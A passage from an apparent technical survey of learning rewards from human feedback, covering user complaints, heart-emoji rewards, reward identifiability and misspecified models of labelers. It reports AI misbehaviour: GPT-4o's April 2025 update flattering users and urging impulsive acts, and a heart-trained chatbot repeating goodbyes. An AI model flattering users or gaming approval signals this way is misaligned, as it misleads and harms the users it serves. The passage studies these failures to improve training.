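On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 37% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On a set of maths problems, accuracy rose only from 53% to 55%. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques for an 8-billion-parameter learner, so the critiques may also have passed on some of the larger model's knowledge.

A program could check most of the answers in these experiments. For open-ended questions, a judge has to decide whether the revision is better, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that judges are often wrong. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, and asked a model to improve all 2,000, both with and without a comment on the error. The model fixed 96% of the errors with the comment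 and 86% without it. But when a stronger model judged the revisions, it preferred the one written without the comment in 38% of cases and the one written with it in 27%. Even when only the revision written with the comment had fixed the error, the judge picked it only 55% of the time.

### Predicting the feedback

Song and colleagues also tried training the policy to predict the critique of its own answer. The loss adds a term with weight w to the usual one:

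loss = reinforcement learning loss − w × log P(critique | prompt, answer)

This gives the policy something to learn from each failure. The untrained model solved 5.8% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, so correct answers were rare at the start of training. The critiques also contained details about the failures.

This method reached 88% on Knights and Knaves and 57% on the maths problems. The trained model could also criticise and revise its own answers without an outside critic, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. But when Li, Li and colleagues tested the method with a different model on their eight benchmarks, it averaged 39.1, slightly below GRPO's 39.6. The added loss also rewards the policy for predicting the critic's feedback even when that feedback is wrong.

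### Feedback on sentences and steps

When GRPO trains on one score per answer, it raises or lowers the probability of every token in the answer together. A low score therefore makes correct sentences less likely along with any wrong ones. These errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but that takes a lot of data.

Feedback on a particular sentence avoids much of this. Jeon and colleagues describe a hypothetical type of feedback called "credit assignment", in which a person picks the best segment of a trajectory. It also works for picking the worst segment if the signs of the rewards are reversed. Suppose an answer has four sentences, three worth 1 and one worth −3, and the learner doesn't know which is the bad one. After a low score for the whole answer, each sentence still has a 25% chance of being the bad one. If a person with β = 1 marks the third sentence as the worst, its chance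 rises to 95%.

People can also label every step of a solution as right or wrong, so a ten-step solution provides ten labels instead of one. Training then applies the approval loss to each step and adds up the results.

Critiques can also vary in detail. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) distinguishes a bare statement that the solution is wrong, the same statement with the correct answer, and a step-by-step evaluation. When Song and colleagues replaced their critiques with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct, training on revisions worked less well on both the puzzles and the maths problems. The full critiques could suggest fixes as well as locate errors, so this test doesn't isolate the value of knowing where the error is.

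Some faults are hard to trace to a particular sentence. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' examples, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it would delete every account, but nothing in the remaining text looks wrong by itself. A step's value can also depend on what follows. An error that the model corrects two lines later may do no harm, but a labeler who judges each step separately would still mark it as wrong.

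### Mining conversations for complaints

Paid labelers produce few comments compared with the number of conversations people have with chatbots. When a user replies "Could you label the y-axis?", the previous answer probably left something out. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such replies in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They sorted the replies into praise, no feedback and four kinds of negative feedback:

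- The user rephrases the request.
- The user points out an error without correcting it.
- The user points out an error and explains how to fix it.
- The user asks for missing information.

In conversations that researchers labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Labelling millions of conversations this way is impractical, so they used GPT-4o-mini instead. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

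Praise was a poor guide to quality. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections, partly because users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Some of these users were trying to get around its safety training and used praise as encouragement.

Complaints are ambiguous too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The complaint shows what this user wants, but the first recipe was a reasonable answer to the question. In their data, a language model classified only 48% of complaints as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

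Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either with the complaint shown or from scratch, and trained smaller models to imitate the rewritten answers. The table shows the scores for WildChat (higher is better). MT-Bench consists of short questions written by people, while WildBench consists of longer, more detailed requests from real users.

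| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Answers with complaints, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers with complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned to infer unstated wishes, which makes answers worse when the request already states everything. They also trained models with KTO, using only whether the feedback was positive or negative. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3.

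Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints are useful and that the problem lies with the judges. In 1,000 real conversations, a large model resolved the user's complaint 89% of the time when it could see the complaint and 70% when it couldn't. For a smaller model, the rates were 53% and 26%. When only the response written with access to the complaint resolved it, the judge picked that response in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

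The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from inserted errors. Another language model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and in real conversations it agreed only slightly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). In Liu and colleagues' comparisons on LMSYS, the rewrite that used the complaint won only 19% of the time when the judge couldn't see the complaint and still only 48% when it could, so poor judging can't fully explain their results. Complaints seem to be useful for fixing a particular answer but less reliable for teaching a model how to answer other people.

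### Training on hearts

Users can also react with a single tap, and recommender systems have long trained on similar signals, such as clicks and likes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the probability that an answer from Meta's chatbot gets a heart emoji from the user, using the loss for approval.

Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the training data. This multiplies every answer's predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so it doesn't affect which answers rank highest.

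The larger problem is that the loss treats the absence of a heart as a negative label, even though most satisfied users don't react. Suppose a factual answer satisfies 90% of users, and one in 2,000 satisfied users adds a heart, while a warm goodbye satisfies 60%, and one in 200 satisfied users adds a heart. The goodbye then gets hearts almost seven times as often as the factual answer, although it satisfies fewer users.

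The real data had a similar bias. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users seldom like being refused. Filtering the training data barely reduced the penalty on refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate reward for safety.

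Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The researchers controlled for some differences in how much people used the chatbot, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to add hearts and to return.

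The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users added hearts. The researchers then trained policies on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and randomly assigned real users to one of three versions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
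|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Random assignment shows that the training caused the extra hearts, but not that users were better off. The 28% increase was about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking to it. Han and colleagues suggest that it might be better to optimise for hearts only among answers that already score highly for helpfulness.

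### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a larger problem with user feedback when it updated GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

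The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT's memory feature, which uses information from earlier conversations, also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

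An additional reward can have this effect if its weight is large enough. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while the thumbs reward scores them 0 and 1.5. With a weight of 0.5 on the thumbs reward, the honest answer has the higher total, 2 to 1.75, but with a weight of 1, the flattering answer does, 2.5 to 2. OpenAI hasn't published a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

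Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. OpenAI's trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the update used as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in them. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

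OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from individual answers than hearts are.

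## How far each feedback type can pin down the reward

Some uncertainty about the reward would remain even with unlimited feedback and a correct model of the oracle. For example, if answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, an oracle that follows the Bradley-Terry model picks A over B 73% of the time. Adding 5 to each utility doesn't change this or any other choice probability, so no number of comparisons can show which set of utilities is right.

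The added constant can also differ between prompts. Suppose a second prompt has answers D and E, with utilities of 3 and 0, and labelers never compare answers across prompts. A reward model that scores the five answers at 7, 6, 5, 3 and 0 fits their choices perfectly, although it ranks C, a wrong answer, above D, the best of the five. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues note, scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends testing a reward model on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and not reading its raw score as a utility.

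Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect when a policy trains with a drift penalty, because the constant cancels. But it can change how answers to different prompts compare, so a developer who kept the three highest-scoring answers across both prompts would keep C and throw away D.

### Rewards that the data can't tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for whether a type of feedback can distinguish two reward functions. It treats the feedback type as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the unlimited data an oracle with that reward would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the data can't distinguish R₁ from R₂. Grouping reward functions that produce the same data gives what the paper calls the invariance partition of f. A learner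 can use the data to find the group that contains the true reward, but can't tell which member of the group it is.

The intended use is another function, g, such as the one that takes a reward function and returns its optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

so that every member of a group gives the same result. Ambiguity also carries over from one step of a calculation to the next. If two rewards lead to the same Q-values, then they lead to the same demonstrations by anyone who chooses actions from those Q-values.

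### Changes that feedback can miss

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another. One of these, potential shaping, gives every state a number Φ and pays the agent for changes in it:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

With γ = 1, a robot might gain 3 whenever it enters the hall and lose 3 whenever it leaves. These cancel on any route through the hall, so the best route stays the same, provided Φ is 0 wherever the task ends. For the robot that loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal, let Φ be minus the number of steps left. A step towards the goal then gets a reward of 0, and a step away gets −2. These rewards equal the optimal advantages from the section on regret, which is why exact advantages work as rewards.

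Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average. The lottery ticket from earlier has a 1% chance of winning. With a reward of 49 for winning and −1 for losing, its average reward is −0.5. A reward of −50 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average. Someone who maximises expected return declines the ticket under either reward, even though the second makes winning worse than losing.

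A monotonic transformation keeps the order of the rewards but changes the gaps between them. The version Skalse and colleagues use also keeps zero at zero, as when the rewards for answers A, B and C change from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 1 and 0. Changing the gaps can change the best decision when results are uncertain. Suppose a model can either give answer B or attempt something more ambitious, which turns out like A 40% of the time and like C otherwise. The attempt has an average reward of 0.8 under the original rewards, less than B's 1, but 1.6 under the new ones. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is a special case that never changes the optimal policy, though it weakens or strengthens the effect of a drift penalty.

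### What each type leaves open

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results for a single, fixed environment. The feedback also can't determine the rewards for events that can't happen in that environment, and the table leaves those out.

| Unlimited feedback | What remains undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Everything except which actions are best | Yes |
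| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noise-free comparisons of segments | The scale, and in some environments any monotonic transformation | Not always |
| Noisy comparisons of segments | Nothing | Yes |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale, and shaping that shifts every return equally | Not always |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping that shifts every return equally | Yes |
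| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping that leaves every return unchanged | Yes |

Optimal demonstrations of answer A fit any reward that puts A first, including one that gives A 2, the wrong answer 1 and the confusing answer 0. Even narrowing the reward this far requires assuming that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, the learner can't infer that an action is worse from the fact that the demonstrator never took it, and a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour.

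A noisy demonstrator's mistakes provide more information, because the demonstrator chooses better actions more often than worse ones. But as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the choice rule depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the demonstrator's behavior. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to econometric work from 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

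Researchers often resolve the ambiguity with a normalisation, a rule that selects one member of the group. For instance, they can use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. For the three answers, this gives −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the true utilities minus 2.41. The rule adds no evidence about which member is the true reward.

Noise-free comparisons reveal more about the reward when the environment adds up rewards over several steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, taking an action worth 1 twice returns 1.9. If the oracle is indifferent between that and one action worth 1.9, the learner can infer the ratio between the two rewards. A language model's answer is a single step, so there are no rewards to add up, and even perfect comparisons reveal only the order of the answers.

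### Why noise can reveal magnitudes

An oracle that never makes mistakes picks the better option 100% of the time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100. An oracle that follows the choice rule makes fewer mistakes as the gap grows, so the frequency of its mistakes measures the gap. To recover a reward exactly, Skalse and colleagues compare a segment of one step with an empty segment, whose return is 0:

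reward = (1/β) × log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability of preferring the step to nothing. With β = 1, a step that wins 88% of the time has a reward of 2. The empty segment also supplies the zero point that comparisons between answers to one prompt lack. As the section on regret showed, segments of equal length can't supply it.

These magnitudes depend heavily on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose the oracle prefers one answer 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is 6.9. Under a model with Gaussian noise, scaled so that a gap of 1 gives a 73% preference in both models, it is 5.0. If the oracle instead picks the worse answer 10% of the time regardless of the gap, the frequencies contain no information about magnitudes. The table's two "Yes" entries for noisy comparisons therefore assume that the learner knows the form of the noise.

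Comparisons between gambles can reveal how much better one outcome is than another, even if people make no mistakes. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and having an even chance of A or C, B's utility must be halfway between those of A and C. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the returns up to an added constant and a scale factor, which is enough to find an optimal policy.

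Pooling labels from people with different preferences creates a further ambiguity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. For example, half of one group might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another group, all six orders might be equally common. Both groups split evenly on every pair, so anonymous single comparisons can't distinguish them. Full rankings can, because nobody in the first group puts B first, but a third of the second group does.

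### A new environment

A reward that gives the right policy in one environment can fail in another. When the chance of winning the lottery is 1%, the true reward and the redistributed reward, which gives −50 for winning, are indistinguishable. If the chance rises to 10%, a ticket is worth 4 on average under the true reward, so the person should buy it, but it is worth −5 under the redistributed reward.

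Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose odds change in the new environment and any value one picks, some reward in the learner's group gives the action that average value there. The theorem covers everything a learner could compute from Q-values, including demonstrations. It also covers comparisons if people judge by regret, because a winning ticket and a losing one involve the same bad decision. If people judge by return, comparing the two tickets shows directly that winning is better. Potential shaping doesn't cause this problem, because the rewards it adds cancel out whatever the odds are.

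A learner can rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. But in the lottery, this would fix the reward for buying a ticket at −0.5, which is wrong as soon as the odds improve.

Some environments also make it impossible to tell two explanations apart. Suppose every rug in a house lies in a dark hallway, and a person always steers the robot around the hallways. They may dislike having the robot on rugs or in the dark, and no type of feedback from that house can show which. The difference matters if the robot is later used in a house with a rug in a bright room.

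Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment can produce a contrast between features that the first can't, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first environment but contradicts feedback from the second. They also compute which weights fit the optimal demonstrations in 200 random layouts of a six-square gridworld. Even with exhaustive demonstrations, some layouts left only a narrow range of weights and others left a very wide one.

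### Exhaustive comparisons and single demonstrations

Larian and colleagues also compare types of feedback within one environment, assuming a teacher who never makes mistakes. Each type then produces inequalities between returns:

- Comparisons can rank any two trajectories.
- Corrections rank two trajectories with the same starting state.
- Demonstrations rank an optimal trajectory above others with the same starting state.
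- Stops rank a halted trajectory above its own continuation.

Corrections, demonstrations and stops are all special cases of comparisons. A reward that fits all possible comparisons therefore also fits all possible feedback of the other three types. This means comparisons leave no more ambiguity than any of the others, and strictly less if they include at least one ranking that the other type doesn't imply. For the three answers, exhaustive demonstrations show that A is best, while exhaustive comparisons also show that B is better than C. Corrections leave more ambiguity than comparisons only when there are several starting states. For answers to a single prompt, exhaustive corrections would also rank every pair.

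With few queries, a demonstration can narrow down the reward more than a comparison. Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, which someone could rank in 3,628,800 ways. A demonstration of the best answer puts it above the other nine and rules out 90% of those rankings, while one comparison rules out half. But further demonstrations of the same answer add nothing, so the other nine stay unranked. Comparisons can eventually rank all ten, though this may take 22 comparisons.

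Larian and colleagues measured how far each feedback type narrowed down the reward in a small gridworld, using 1 to 20 random queries of each type. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of possible reward weights. Comparisons left a wide range at first but nearly matched demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off at a much wider range than either. However, counting queries favours demonstrations, because writing an answer usually takes far longer than choosing between two.

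The situations people see also affect how the feedback types rank. In another set of gridworlds, where the main danger was lava, random stops were more informative than random comparisons. Stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

The result for unlimited feedback seems to conflict with the earlier table, in which optimal demonstrations are always enough to find an optimal policy and noise-free comparisons are not. The two differ in whether actions can have chance outcomes. Larian and colleagues treat a demonstration as a statement that one trajectory is better than others, which is correct when the result of each action is certain, as it was in the test environments. When results are uncertain, as with the gamble in the section on regret, watching a rational person decline a lottery ticket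 can settle whether it is worth buying, but perfect rankings of its possible outcomes can't.

### Goals and errors

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the oracle turns utility into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner knows the policy for every possible situation and has to infer p and R from it.

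They prove that any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy anyway. Whatever the learner then does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits the behaviour gives it at least half the worst possible regret. A labeler who always writes answer A could be described in any of these ways:

- They want A and plan well.
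- They want nothing and write A out of habit.
- They want C and always do the opposite of what would get it.

The choice rule has the same problem. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as utilities of −2, −1 and 0 with β = −1. Developers avoid it by assuming β is positive, which means people do better than chance at getting what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behavior doesn't identify the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Given any sensible pair, a few extra instructions can compute its policy and define a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. Combining this reward with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward gives an empty explanation that is never much longer than the sensible one. Reversing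 the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds little length. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't remove the problem.

They also argue for the conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones. In experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for chocolate. A sensible explanation has to classify this effect as a bias and paying more for better chocolate as a preference, but the observed policy doesn't contain that distinction.

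One objection to this part of the argument is that a program can contain extra information about how behaviour arises and still be the shortest one that produces it. If people's behaviour does come from goals and a flawed planner, describing both might be the most compact way to reproduce it. The argument also seems too broad, since the same reasoning would let a physicist "explain" the universe with a law that lists everything that happens. But the objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because "maximise this reward" and "minimise this cost" take about the same space to write. A learner needs to know which is right if it acts for people rather than only predicting them.

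*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the claim that human values are irreducibly complex. People value many things as means to others, so a learner can infer some values from others. For example, someone may want a flu vaccine because they want to stay healthy. This could make the sensible explanation much shorter. But the inference assumes that people choose reasonable means to their ends, which is already an assumption about the planner.

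Observing how a person reaches a decision could also help identify their reward. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging from his confident manner that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculations differ. To use that difference, an observer would have to know what each part of the calculation represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a short program with labelled variables.

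Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about what others want. One example, from *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022), is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. The paper compares such assumptions to labelled data and says a full list would be too complex to write out by hand.

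Even for a simple comparison, RLHF developers have to assume that labelers asked to pick the better answer are trying to do so. Adding more assumptions doesn't guarantee a unique result. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) gave a learner models of values and norms in a simple setting and searched the possibilities exhaustively, but still couldn't easily avoid ambiguity about how much people cared about each one. Counterfactual cases helped reduce this ambiguity without requiring too many questions.

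## When the model of the person is wrong

Every reward model relies on an assumption about how people turn what they want into feedback, and that assumption is never exactly right. It can specify the wrong choice set, or treat feedback based on regret as if it were based on return. It can also be wrong about how often people make mistakes, which biases they have, whether they all want the same thing, and how much they can see.

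### Overestimating reliability

The rationality coefficient β determines how unlikely a mistake is. With utilities of 2 for A and 0 for C, a labeler with β = 1 picks C over A 12% of the time. With β = 5, the probability would be about 0.005%, so a learner that assumes β = 5 treats one such choice as near-proof that A's utility isn't 2 higher than C's.

Suppose the learner starts with even odds that A's reward is 2 higher than C's, which is true, or that the two rewards are equal. The labeler's real β is 1, and they pick A in seven of eight comparisons, about as often as expected.

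| Assumed β | Each choice of A changes the odds of the truth by | The choice of C changes them by | Probability of the truth after all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.20 | ÷ 1.25 | 74% |
| 1 | × 1.76 | ÷ 4.2 | 93% |
| 5 | × 2.00 | ÷ 11,000 | 1% |

A correct choice can at most double the odds here, while the penalty for a mistake grows exponentially with β. Underestimating β therefore slows learning, but overestimating it leaves the learner further from the truth than it was before any labels. More labels with the same proportion of mistakes would make this worse.

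Ghosal and colleagues prove that this penalty grows exponentially, and argue that the learner also becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. They also claim that if the oracle never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. That isn't true in general, because a larger reward gap than the true one always makes a choice of A over C more likely. But their simulations support the advice to err on the low side, since underestimating β made the learned reward values less accurate but hardly affected the resulting behaviour.

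β only multiplies the rewards, so a learner with unlimited comparisons and no limits on the reward could make up for assuming β = 5 by shrinking every gap between rewards to a fifth of its true size. It would still rank the answers correctly, but a policy trained on those rewards with λ = 1 would give A 40% of the time instead of 67%. In the table, and in the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the learner couldn't shrink the gaps because the size of the candidate rewards was fixed.

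### Fitting β to each type of feedback

For the same reason, ordinary feedback can't determine β unless something else fixes the scale of the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues fix it with calibration tasks, in which people give feedback according to a reward the researchers already know. If people who know that A is worth 2 and C is worth 0 pick A over C 70% of the time, the best estimate of β is log(0.7/0.3)/2, or 0.42. Each type of feedback gets its own estimate, since a demonstration can be much harder to give than a comparison.

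They tested this on maps of 100 coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours. A simulated oracle gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, and then five on an unknown one. The estimates of β were off by about 0.05 for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. When the oracle was very unreliable, the fitted value led to much better behaviour than the usual default of β = 1, and did about as well as the true value.

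People's mistakes aren't just random, so the researchers also simulated three systematic biases:

- Myopia: the person discounts future rewards too steeply.
- Extremal bias: the person judges an experience by its best moment instead of its total.
- Optimism: the person overestimates the probability of good outcomes.

They model optimism with

believed probability ∝ true probability × exp(τ × value of the outcome)

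where τ sets the strength of the bias, and a negative τ makes the person a pessimist. Take the lottery ticket from earlier, with a 1% chance of gaining 49 and a 99% chance of losing 1. Someone with τ = 0.1 would believe that the chance of winning is 60%, and would buy it eagerly. A learner that thinks this person knows the odds would have to conclude that they enjoy buying tickets.

No value of β exactly describes people with systematic biases, but fitting β still helped with some biases. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random behaviour, learning from demonstrations by an oracle with both myopia and extremal bias gave an average regret of 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β didn't help with optimism, and regret rose as that bias grew in either direction. For myopic oracles, fitting β also improved learning from comparisons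 but made little difference for stops.

Fitting β worked for moderate myopia partly because roughly the same value suited every reward, so the value from the calibration tasks carried over to other tasks. For optimists, the best β varied more across rewards. This makes sense, because optimism distorts only choices with uncertain outcomes, such as whether to buy a lottery ticket.

Extreme biases caused a different problem. A person who hardly looks beyond the next step behaves much the same under many different rewards, so the true one can't be identified with any value of β. When the person was extremely optimistic or pessimistic, none of the candidate rewards explained their behaviour well.

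Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each participant provided five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five given rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting improved learning from demonstrations, which people gave using deliberately slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request, because a learner with β = 1 for both types didn't account for the demonstrations being less reliable.

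Some of this advantage came from the study's use of slippery controls. Calibration also requires people to adopt someone else's goal, and a labeler may be more or less careful with an artificial reward than with their own preferences.

### When a known bias helps

A bias can also make behaviour more informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic under four possible rewards, which gave different weights to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars under all four, so the manoeuvre didn't show which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged normally otherwise.

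The learner's model included the correct number of steps each driver planned ahead. It typically assigned the true reward a probability of 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps, and 25%, the same as guessing, for seven.

Chan and colleagues compared eight kinds of irrationality with perfect rationality in 20 small random environments. Given enough data, seven of the eight, each at its best setting, were more informative about the reward than rational behaviour. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. Random noise was among the seven because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of differences in reward.

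All of this requires the correct model of the bias. When the learner treated biased people as merely noisy, its inferences were so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For instance, a short-sighted person may settle for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes they saw both will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

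An approximate model was often enough, though. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually gave better results than one that treated the person's mistakes as random noise. So did a model with the wrong form of myopia. But these people were simulated, and nearly all had a single bias defined by a formula. Real people have several biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have described yet.

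### How much damage a small error can do

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a negative and a positive result about whether small errors in the model of the person cause only small errors in the reward inferred from demonstrations.

The negative result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The proof gives this person extra tendencies to take the exact actions in the dataset. Each tendency covers such a narrow range of actions that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but the learner's data contains only those actions. A real person is unlikely to have biases that match the data this way.

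The positive result rules out such spikes by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour

so a better model of the person lowers the limit on the error. The divergence has its own bound in terms of particular biases, but this can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.98 and an assumed one of 0.99, the formula limits the divergence to 400. Even a model that guesses uniformly among four actions has a divergence of at most 1.39.

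The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues collected demonstrations from ten people playing the game Lunar Lander. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them and treated it as the real human behaviour. As they moved the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards this policy, the learner's estimate of where the player wanted to land improved steadily. However, the unknown reward was a single number, which leaves few ways for the inference to go wrong.

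In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that when almost any reward function is allowed and data is unlimited, a learner that assumes the wrong β still ranks policies correctly. If the learner only needs the optimal policy, it can assume the choice rule even when people's mistakes follow some other pattern, as long as the best action in every situation is still the most likely one. A learner that assumes perfect demonstrations does not tolerate such errors.

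Mistakes about the discount factor can do much more harm. Potential shaping, from the previous section, leaves behaviour unchanged only for one discount factor. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. The learner can't rule out a reward with the extra term 0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Under the true discount factor, this term is harmless shaping plus a bonus of 0.01 × Φ(next state), which can change behaviour. If Φ is 1,000 in the hall and 0 elsewhere, the robot gets a bonus of 10 for every step that ends in the hall. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, a smaller error in the discount factor doesn't limit the damage.

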